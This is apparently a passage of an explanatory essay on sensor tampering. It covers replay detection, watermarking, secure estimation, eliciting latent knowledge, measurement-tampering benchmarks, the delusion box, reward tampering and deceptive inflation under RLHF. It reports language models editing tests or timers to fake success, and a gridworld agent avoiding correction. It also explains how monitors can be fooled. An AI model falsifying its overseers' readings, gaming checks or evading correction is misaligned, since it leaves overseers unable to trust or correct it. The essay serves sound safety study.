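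The efference copy might seem to expose a replay, since the controller is sending today's commands and the readings are responses to last week's. But a feedback controller bases its commands on its estimate of the state, and the recording now determines that estimate. Suppose the command is always $L$ times the estimate. The difference between the controller's prediction now and its prediction at the same point in the recording is then multiplied at each step by

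$$(a + bL)(1 - K)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $K$ are the terms of the Kalman filter. Weerakkody and colleagues give the general form of this condition. If the factor is between −1 and 1, the difference dies away. For example, with a gain of 0.62 and a controller that halves any deviation at each step, the factor is 0.19, and less than 1% of the difference remains after three steps. The controller is then sending the same commands as it did during the recording. The replayed readings fit those commands, so the chi-squared detector sounds no more often than it does when nothing is wrong.

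### A secret variation in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking in 2009. The controller adds a small, secret random variation to each command and checks whether the sensor readings show its effect. Weerakkody and colleagues liken the variation to a nonce, a random number that one party to a secure exchange sends to another to check that the reply is fresh.

On the water line, the controller could toss a coin at each step and add or subtract 1 litre a minute. Let $w_t$ be the variation, +1 or −1, and let $e_t$ be the reading minus what the controller would have predicted without the variation. The controller averages their product over $n$ steps:

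$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, e_t$$

If the meter is live, $e_t$ is the variation plus noise. Since $w_t^2 = 1$, each product $w_t e_t$ is 1 plus or minus the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 2 and 100 steps, the products average about 1, with a standard error of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$.

A replayed reading carries an old variation unrelated to the current one, so the products average 0. The standard error is slightly larger, about 0.22, because the old variation adds to the noise. The average should therefore be about 1 ± 0.2 for a live meter and 0 ± 0.2 for a replay, so the controller can raise an alarm if the average falls below 0.5.

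| Steps | False alarms with a live meter | Replays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 0.08% |

If +1 and −1 are equally common, $C$ is half the difference between the average error after +1 and the average error after −1. It therefore estimates the command's effect, much like Wilkins and Stathis's comparison between acting and doing nothing. The coin toss ensures that nothing else in the plant is correlated with the command.

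The variation makes control less accurate, because the controller deliberately misses its target by a litre a minute. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) describe the method as trading control performance for detection. Halving the variation quadruples the number of steps the controller needs to detect a replay equally well. In a simulated plant with four water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues considered watermarks that added between 10% and 100% to the penalty the controller is designed to minimise. More recently, *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) presents a method for designing the watermark, the controller and the state estimator together. In 1,000 simulated runs with each of two types of watermark, this method detected more replays, and did so sooner, while keeping control performance within a set bound.

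Watermarks can also help separate attacks from ordinary faults. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares a correlation test like the one above with the chi-squared detector in simulations. The correlation test detected replays better. During a simulated sensor fault, only the chi-squared detector raised an alarm, because the faulty readings still carried the watermark. An alarm from the chi-squared detector alone therefore suggests a fault.

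A missing watermark may mean a replay, but it doesn't prove one. The watermark will also be missing if the meter is stuck, or if the meter works but the valve is jammed. The test covers the whole path from command to reading, so it can't show where the path is broken.

### Forgers who know the system

A forger who sees the commands, including the variations, can feed them into a copy of the forward model to produce readings with the right watermark. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* concludes that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme detects only attackers who eavesdrop on the system without trying to learn how it works.

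Some attackers can forge readings without seeing the commands. Suppose an attacker diverts three litres a minute from the pipe and adds three to every live reading. The altered readings still have the right noise and watermark because they come from the real meter. The attacker only has to know the effect of their own interference well enough to cancel it.

Weerakkody and colleagues propose a "moving target" for such cases. The defender adds equipment whose behaviour changes on a secret schedule, and measures that too. On the water line, this could be a side loop off the main pipe whose resistance keeps changing. Diverting water would also change the flow in the loop, by an amount the attacker can't calculate without the schedule.

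They tested this on the simulated tanks with an attacker who interfered with the pumps and tried to subtract the effect from the readings. An attacker who knew the schedule could change the water levels significantly without being detected. The defender easily detected an attacker who knew only the schedule's statistics, even when the changes were small. The defence still depends on secrecy, now about the plant as well as the commands.

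### How many sensors can an attacker corrupt?

A second sensor can show whether the meter or the valve is at fault. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a false measurement, which changes only the reading, from a real change, which can also affect everything downstream. If the meter shows zero but the tank is filling at the usual rate, the meter is wrong. If the tank has stopped filling, the valve has probably jammed.

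A determined attacker will falsify the tank gauge as well. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate. In their model,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

where $x_t$ is a list of state variables, $y_t$ is a list of readings from $p$ sensors, and $e_t$ is what the attacker adds. The entries of $e_t$ are zero for honest sensors and can be anything at all for corrupted ones. Known commands can be added without changing the result.

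The estimator can recover the state despite any $q$ corrupted sensors if and only if every two different states would eventually produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors. So $q$ must be less than half of $p$, the number of sensors. For example, if four meters measure the flow in the same pipe, and two read ten while two read zero, either pair could be corrupted. With five meters and at most two corrupted, at least three show the true flow.

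Sensors can be checked against one another even if they measure different things, because the system's dynamics connect their readings. A rising tank level, for instance, implies a flow. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach the highest possible $q$ once the estimator has as many rounds of readings as there are state variables. That maximum is one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. A real plant may be an exception, because "almost all" refers to randomly chosen systems. If only one gauge ever responds to the level in a side tank, for example, a false reading from that gauge can't be detected.

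The result also depends on strong assumptions: the estimator knows the dynamics exactly, there is no noise, and the attacker corrupts the same sensors throughout. A learned forward model doesn't meet the first assumption, so its errors will look like small attacks. With noisy sensors, a small falsification can pass for noise, although *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example in which an estimator can still identify two usable sensors when an adversary may have corrupted any one of three.

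The best estimator searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, and the time this takes can grow very quickly with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues give a faster method, but it is guaranteed to give the right answer only under a stricter condition.

Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can stabilise the plant despite the attacks, the plant's true state can also be recovered, so there is no advantage in trying to stabilise it without working out that state.

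### Leading a robot to the wrong place

An attacker who controls every sensor can choose where an agent ends up. In *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025) simulated a robot that finds its position from the signal strength of three radio towers. The robot assumes that each tower transmits at a fixed power, but a second agent, the producer, secretly changes each tower's power so that the signals always match a single, plausible position.

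The robot started at (20, 30) and steered towards its goal at (40, 40). The producer wanted it at (0, 0). After 31 stages the robot was close to (0, 0), but its estimated position was (40, 40).

Medici and colleagues then gave the robot a simple motion model, which rejected any position too far from the previous one. The producer had to change the signals more gradually, over 64 stages instead of 31, but the robot still ended up in the wrong place.

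That motion model limits the length of an apparent step but does not account for the commanded direction. Using an efference copy would make the attack harder. If the robot compared each apparent step with the step it had commanded, and allowed a mismatch of at most 0.5 units in each direction, its estimated and true positions could drift apart by at most 0.5 units in each direction per stage. For the attack to succeed, they must end up 40 units apart in each direction, so it would take at least 80 stages. Allowing no mismatch would prevent the attack, but a real robot has to allow some because its wheels slip.

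The attacker in the simulation knew everything, including the robot's true position and steering rule, and the robot's only defence against false signals was a plausibility check. The result shows that such a check achieves little against a patient attacker, but it doesn't show how easily someone could carry out this attack on a real robot.

### When the agent controls the overseer's sensors

Now suppose that the controller's own action falsifies the readings of the meter its engineers use to judge its work. A watermark in the commands is useless here, because the controller has access to the watermark. The engineers could secretly make small changes to something else, such as the supply pressure, and check that the readings respond. This would expose a replayed recording, but not live readings that the controller had scaled up. Extra sensors help only if the controller can tamper with fewer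 than half of them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem at the Alignment Research Center with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's complicated machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. The system works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
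2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a good judgement, and carries them out.

The search may find a plan that stops a thief, or one that tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. If both plans produce identical videos, no one can tell them apart by watching more carefully. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls such a failure structural, meaning that no function of the available signals could detect it. Detecting it requires a new source of information. An incidental failure is one that a known monitor would have caught if anyone had installed it.

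Christiano and colleagues propose using the predictor itself to detect tampering. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, it must in some way represent the tampering. People could then use that representation to check whether the camera would still show the room, and reject any plan where it wouldn't, without understanding how the plan worked. The predictor may not represent where the diamond has gone, since that may no longer affect the video, but knowing that the video is false would be enough to reject the plan.

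### Two reporters with the same training score

The predictor's developers would add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce.

The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

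| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Yes | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, obvious tampering | Yes | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, tampering that people can't detect | No | Stolen | Safe |

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which depends only on its answers to the training questions. The two reporters give the same answers to all of these, so their losses are equal, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't change that. Developers can't fix this by adding the last row to the training data, because people would label it "safe". If a case like that slips in, the direct translator's answer is marked wrong and the human simulator's is marked right, so training favours the human simulator.

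Training will still produce one or the other, and it isn't obvious which. The direct translator seems more natural because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, but the predictor may not use human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Translating between the two could be simple, as it is in that example, or harder than imitating a person who watches the video.

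The same problem arises on the water line. Even if the controller's forward model predicts that no water will flow after it tampers with the meter, the engineers can't rely on the controller to tell them so when asked. If it learned to report from cases in which the meter was accurate, its training didn't distinguish reporting that water is flowing from reporting that the meter shows flow.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so rewarding reporters whose answers differ would rule out a pure human simulator. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by making its answers depend on an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the voltage on a wire, so the reward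 alone doesn't guarantee a direct translator.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) tested a version of this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They assumed that overseers have several measurements of the same outcome and that a model can predict them all. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones. Every measurement is positive in both cases, but the outcome is good only in the real successes.

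They built four datasets of text.

| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | How the measurements can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" object remains in a Python list | The list's shine, hardness and printed description | Code leaves a decoy or rewrites the functions that do the measuring |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions | The AI forges the evidence |
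| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has three matching features | Other edits produce similar features |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Its test results | A wrong program passes every test |

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which they are sometimes wrong. The detector has no access to the true outcomes for the untrusted part. The vault's developers likewise know the right answers only in the easy cases.

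Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When tampering is rare, most of a detector's warnings can be false even if its score is high. For example, a detector might catch 90% of fake successes and wrongly flag 10% of real ones. If one apparent success in five is fake, as in the untrusted training data for the vault, 69% of its warnings are correct, compared with only 8% if one in a hundred is fake.

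One of their techniques is to look for signs of failed tampering. Suppose a controller tries to falsify three meters, and each attempt works 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three work 73% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, the meters disagree, which shows that something is wrong even if nobody knows the true flow. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to recognise cases with inconsistent measurements. They then used the probe to score cases in which all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would look similar to failed tampering inside the model.

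This technique and three others beat the simple baselines on the vault dataset. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked fake successes above real ones. The same probe was clearly better than the baselines on text properties, but no technique beat the baselines on function correctness. The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. Its discussion says they almost matched it on the vault and the stories, while its account of the results describes a clear gap on both.

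Roger and colleagues point out that the two datasets with the weakest results contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. The weak results could therefore be due to the techniques or to unrealistic datasets. The models were also small, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Most importantly, the researchers created the discrepancies themselves, so no model was trying to avoid detection. An agent that learned from being caught might stop making the failed attempts that the best technique relies on.

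In a post about *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guess that tampering is the most important and tractable part of eliciting latent knowledge. A reader objects in a comment that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Both may be right. A water line can have a dozen gauges, but it is hard to think of three independent ways to measure whether strategic advice was good.

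### Detectors since 2025

*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025), the most direct successor, addresses the problem that several rules can fit the same training data. It trains a group of classifiers to agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the others. In the vault example, one classifier might learn to detect the diamond and another to detect a good-looking video. The paper reports "strong performance" on the tampering benchmark. The method can separate the two rules, but someone still has to work out which classifier detects the diamond, and in the hardest cases people can't check.

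Mechanistic anomaly detection is the broader problem of detecting when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Three meters may agree because water is flowing or because someone has rewritten all three readings, and a detector might distinguish the two cases by how the model arrives at its prediction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far a set of trusted examples accounts for a model's behaviour on a new input. The method scored at least 0.98 AUROC on language models with several types of backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. It also worked on backdoors disguised well enough to defeat detectors that use only the model's internal activity.

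That is better evidence about evasion than the 2023 benchmark provides, but a detector's score on backdoors doesn't show how well it would detect tampering. An attacker plants a backdoor on purpose, and its trigger may be much easier to spot than a plan that corrupts a sensor. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes this problem in its own tests, in which a model behaved differently depending on whether "Alice" or "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. Because realistic triggers are likely to be much more subtle, the researchers made the task harder by using many names, with different ones in the trusted data and the test.

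## When does an agent gain by blinding or falsifying a sensor?

An agent gains by blinding or falsifying a sensor when its score depends on the reading rather than on what the reading measures. An agent that cares only about the state of the world will nearly always expect to do at least as well with a working sensor. The exceptions are when reading the sensor uses resources, changes the outcome, or leads whoever reads it to make worse choices.

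### Why free information is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is.) *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

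Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of action $A_j$ in state $H_i$. An agent that acts without looking can expect

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

If it first makes an observation with possible results $E_k$, it can expect

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

The second quantity is never smaller, because an agent that looks can still take the action it would have taken without looking. It is larger if no single action is best after every possible result.

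Suppose the controller on the water line assigns a 20% probability to a burst pipe. Opening the valve is worth 10 if the pipe is sound and −30 if it has burst, and keeping the valve shut is worth 0. Without a gauge, the controller opens the valve, because the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$. Now give it a free pressure gauge that is right 90% of the time. It opens the valve only when the gauge shows normal pressure, and the expected value rises to $0.72 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 30 = 6.6$.

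The guarantee holds only under the agent's own probabilities. If the gauge is actually stuck at "low", the controller will keep the valve shut and get 0 instead of 2. So when the sensor model is wrong, reading the gauge can do harm even though the agent expects it to help.

### What the proof assumes

Good's proof is valid, so every counterexample has to break one of its assumptions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that a free plot summary spoils a crime novel for a reader who wanted the suspense. In another of its cases, someone predicts whether the agent will look and sets the payoffs accordingly. The proof also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 20% and 60%", under the plausible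 decision rules for such beliefs.

A subtler assumption is that the agent can tell which evidence it has received. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, imagine a clock with a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. Before you look, each bet has a 50% chance of paying, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look.

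The example depends on the disputed claim that a person who glances at the hand may not know exactly which three positions the glance has left open. If they did know, they could work out that the hand was on the middle one. Ahmed and Salow argue only that this claim is plausible enough to stop Good's theorem from being a platitude. The problem should not arise for a controller that records an exact number from a meter, since the exact reading is available to it.

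For tampering, the most important assumption is that the utility $u_{ij}$ depends only on the action and the state, not on the reading $E_k$. Most reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, because the agent's reward arrives through a sensor.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what happens when an agent can write its own observations. Their agents are idealized, with unlimited computing power. Between each agent and the world stands a *delusion box*, which applies a function $d$ of the agent's choosing to whatever the world sends:

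$$o_t = d(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, mostly by informal arguments rather than complete proofs.

| What the agent maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
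| Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Does not use the box consistently |

The reward-maximizing agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it averages $\bar r$ without the box, it will start to use the box at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds

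$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.8 needs about 83%, while one that averages 0.5 needs 67%. On this bound, an agent that does its job worse has a lower threshold for tampering.

This agent can overwrite the reward and let every other observation through, so it doesn't have to blind itself. In a second version of the set-up, the environment can alter the agent's program, and Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-maximizer then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. With its reward fixed at the maximum, its remaining risk is that something will stop it from collecting that reward. It needs accurate information to prevent that, so an overseer could not count on tampering to leave such an agent helpless.

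The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it learns nothing about the world from a sequence it wrote itself. But it would be unsuitable as a water controller, because it would open valves only to find out what happens.

### Would a prediction-minimizing agent sit in the dark?

The agent that maximizes correct predictions resembles the animal in the dark-room problem, a well-known objection to active inference. If an animal acts only to reduce its prediction errors, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it.

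Supporters of the theory reply that an animal measures surprise against expectations it did not learn in the room. It expects to be fed and warm, and if it is starving in the dark, the signals from its body are very improbable given those expectations. Many versions of the theory also give the agent a reason to seek observations that will reduce its uncertainty, much as the knowledge-seeker does.

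The reply works only if some expectations stay fixed. Suppose the controller expects a flow reading near ten on 99% of steps and a missing reading (⊥) on the other 1%. If surprise is measured as $-\log_2 p$, a normal reading has 0.01 bits of surprise and a missing one has 6.6, so disconnecting the meter increases surprise. But if the controller keeps relearning these frequencies, it will come to expect ⊥ after a long enough disconnection, and the surprise will disappear.

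A fixed expectation of this kind functions as a goal. That makes the theory more plausible as an account of animals, but it also means that prediction alone does not explain what they do. The fixed expectation also does not prevent falsification, because a forged reading of ten carries the same 0.01 bits as a real one. The controller could therefore satisfy its expectation without moving any water.

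### Computing utility on the model's estimate

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed restoring the assumption that the delusion box violates. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard's example is an owner who can't see or hear their dogs but is content because they believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen. An owner who cares about the dogs has no use for a recording of happy dogs, since it would make that belief less accurate.

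Hibbard tests the idea on a small artificial world with three on-off variables that cycle through a fixed sequence, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned this world correctly will not do this, because it needs its observations to track the hidden variable. With accurate observations it can match that variable every time, but after a hundred steps of overwriting them, unnoticed flips would cut its accuracy to about 66%.

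The protection is only as strong as the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a world with no randomness, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and has no further reason to observe. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, so "the water reaching the tank" may match nothing in the model the controller ends up with, or the wrong thing. The evidence is two worked examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

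### Changing the reward function or changing its inputs

An agent can raise its measured reward by interfering with the program that computes the reward or with the information that program receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat these as separate problems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A controller tampers with the reward function if it edits the scoring program to award full marks for any flow. If it instead makes the meter show ten, it tampers with the function's input, and the scoring program still works as intended.

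"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" proposes having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function, because it scores the results with the old version. But this can create a new problem. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, and a user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent may therefore avoid the user, because it would move fewer rocks after the correction.

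- An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its current function and plans for the effects of changing it avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current function but plans as though it would never change neither avoids the user nor tampers, and ends up collecting diamonds.

An agent with the last design has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that try to learn what the user really wants and treat the user's corrections as evidence. These agents may seek out corrections, but someone has to specify how corrections relate to the user's wishes, and a mistake in that specification can lead the agent to ignore a valid correction.

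None of this protects the reward function's inputs. The current reward function gives a forged reading of ten the same maximum reward as a real one. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's belief state.

| Remedy | Removes the incentive to change the reward function? | Removes the incentive to falsify its inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans by the current function, ignoring future changes | Yes | No |
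| Learn the user's intended reward | Yes, but the agent may press the user for information | No |
| Compute reward from the whole history of actions and observations | No | In principle, if someone can write such a function |
| Compute reward from the agent's belief state | No | Yes, if the function interprets the beliefs correctly |

A designer can combine a remedy from the top half of the table with one from the bottom half. The guarantees depend on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. If an agent's partners can read its reward function, the agent might change that function to look more cooperative.

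### How a wrong model reopens the problem

A reward function that takes an agent's beliefs as input has to interpret them correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would reward the opposite behaviour in the new one, although nothing in the world has changed. If the function misinterprets only some beliefs, the agent can score well by bringing itself to hold those beliefs.

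The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. Suppose the meter was accurate throughout training, so the controller learned that a reading of ten litres a minute means a flow of ten litres a minute 99% of the time. It then discovers a recalibration command that makes the meter show ten. Nobody has measured the flow after that command, so the model infers it from the reading and assigns a 99% probability to a flow of ten litres a minute. A utility function based on the model's estimate will then favour recalibrating the meter over repairing the pump.

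This controller treats a reading it set itself as evidence about the water, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call an auto-suggestive delusion. The engineers can correct this with a few training cases in which the controller recalibrates the meter and a tank gauge shows that no water arrived. Without such cases, nothing in its training requires the model to distinguish the water from the reading. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a model trained to predict observations needs to represent progress on the task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress.

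An error about the meter can survive for a long time, because the controller has falsified the readings that would normally expose it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than this, but that is true of gross errors, such as the paper's example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

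### Tampering by trained models

Agents now have the ability to tamper seriously, which Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly lacked. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported language models that tampered with the scoring of programming tasks. Some edited the tests their code had to pass or made the scoring program report a success, which changes the reward function. Others interfered with the timer that measured their code's speed, which falsifies an input.

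These reports show that trained models sometimes tamper, but not why. A model may work out that tampering will raise its score, or it may repeat a shortcut that scored well in training, even when nobody is computing a reward. The remedies in the table address only the first cause, because they remove the incentive to tamper but not a habit the model has already learned.

### Filling in the score for a disconnected sensor

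Engineers who score an agent also have to decide what to record when a sensor stops reporting. Recording zero can reward the agent for hiding penalties, as in the pump example. Recording the expected score seems fairer, but the result depends on whose prediction the engineers use and when it was made.

Suppose the controller's score for a job lies between 0 and 1, and the controller expects 0.8 at the start. Partway through, it gets a sign of how the job is going, which is good four times in five. A good sign raises the expected score to 0.95, and a bad sign lowers it to 0.2. The probability-weighted average of these two values equals the starting expectation, since $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.8$.

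If the engineers fill in the original forecast of 0.8 for any disconnected job, the controller should disconnect the sensor after every bad sign. It then gets 0.8 where it could have expected 0.2, and its average score rises to

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.92$$

Good's theorem still applies, since the early sign is free information and can't lower the controller's expected utility. The result is unwelcome because the controller uses the sign to decide when to be measured, and the water line works no better than before.

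The engineers can remove this gain by filling in the expected score given everything the controller knew when it disconnected the sensor. Call that information $I$ and the true score $Y$. By the law of iterated expectations,

$$E\big[E[Y \mid I]\big] = E[Y]$$

After a bad sign, the engineers fill in 0.2, the score the controller could have expected with the sensor connected. No rule for when to disconnect can raise the average, provided that $I$ includes the decision to disconnect and any effect it has on the job. For example, if the controller works less carefully once nobody is measuring, the filled-in score must fall.

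In practice, this solution requires the engineers to see the early sign itself, in a log the controller can't edit. If they instead ask the controller for its latest estimate, it has an incentive to report 0.8.

The equation also holds only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the controller's model predicts an average score of 0.8 on a kind of job that really averages 0.5. By its own estimate, the controller gains nothing by disconnecting, but doing so raises its recorded score by 0.3 on average. A learning algorithm that reinforces high-scoring actions will therefore come to favor disconnecting through trial and error. Engineers could detect and correct the faulty estimate by checking a random sample of disconnected jobs by some other means.

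### When silence counts as bad news

Engineers who can't see the early sign can still draw conclusions from the disconnection. Economists have studied the same problem in firms that choose whether to reveal the quality of their products. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed independently in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers will assume that a firm that stays silent has the worst possible product, so almost every firm will disclose.

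The argument works by *unravelling*. Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers assume that a silent firm is average, at 3. Firms with a 4 or 5 then do better by disclosing. That leaves silent firms with an average of 2, so firms with a 3 disclose as well. The average falls to 1.5, so firms with a 2 also disclose, and only firms with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosing.

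*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for high guesses, and receivers for accurate ones. Senders revealed about 95% of fours and fives, but hid most twos. Hiding twos was profitable because receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent.

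Experience helped only when people got prompt feedback. Over 45 rounds, those who learned the true number after every round and took turns in both roles came to play as predicted. Switching roles without this feedback made little difference, and statistics on how often people disclosed each number were not enough either. An overseer who rarely finds out what a silent sensor would have shown is in the same position as the receivers who got no feedback.

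Silence is also weaker evidence of bad news when there are innocent reasons for it. Unravelling fails when disclosure is costly or when the sender may have no information to disclose, according to teaching slides from Duke University (2025). Some senders with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for senders without bad news.

Sensors break by accident, so the latter condition usually applies to them. Suppose the controller's sensor fails by chance on 10% of jobs, whatever the early sign, and the controller disconnects it after every bad sign. Of 100 jobs, 20 are then silent because of a bad sign and 8 because of an accident after a good one. The average true score of the silent jobs is

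$$\frac{20 \times 0.2 + 8 \times 0.95}{28} \approx 0.41$$

Engineers who know the controller's policy will fill in 0.41, which makes the overall average right but does not remove the incentive to disconnect the sensor. The controller still gains 0.21 by disconnecting it after a bad sign, and this gain is offset by undervaluing jobs that went well but lost their sensor by accident. The engineers could instead fill in zero for every job with a missing reading. That would deter the controller, but it would also lose the controller 0.95 for a typical accident after a good sign. A tamper-proof record of why the sensor stopped reporting would let the engineers avoid both errors.

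Unravelling also assumes that a sender can't falsify what it discloses. If the controller can forge a reading, it doesn't need to withhold one.

### Training on what the overseer can see

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a language model's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of what the language model did.

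In their analysis, a person who sees an observation $o$ forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the events $s$ behind it, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Where $G(s)$ is the true value of the events and $o(s)$ is what the person sees of them, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximize

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Similarly, suppose the water line's controller can either try to repair a pump or leave it alone. A repair attempt works 40% of the time and is worth 5 if it works and −5 if it fails. Leaving the pump alone is worth 0. The engineers see only a log, which is empty if the controller did nothing or hid a failure. They think there is an 80% chance that an empty log means the controller did nothing, so they value it at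 $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$.

| What the controller does | True average value | Average value to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pump alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries the repair and shows any errors | −1 | −1 |
| Tries the repair and hides any errors | −1 | 1.4 |
| Leaves the pump alone and spends 0.5 on a log that proves it | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The best policy is to leave the pump alone, but training on the engineers' judgements favours trying the repair and hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent makes people overestimate its performance more than they would under the best policy. If the controller couldn't hide errors, training would instead favour keeping the log. They call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up some performance to correct people's underestimate of it. They prove that when events fully determine what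 people see, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

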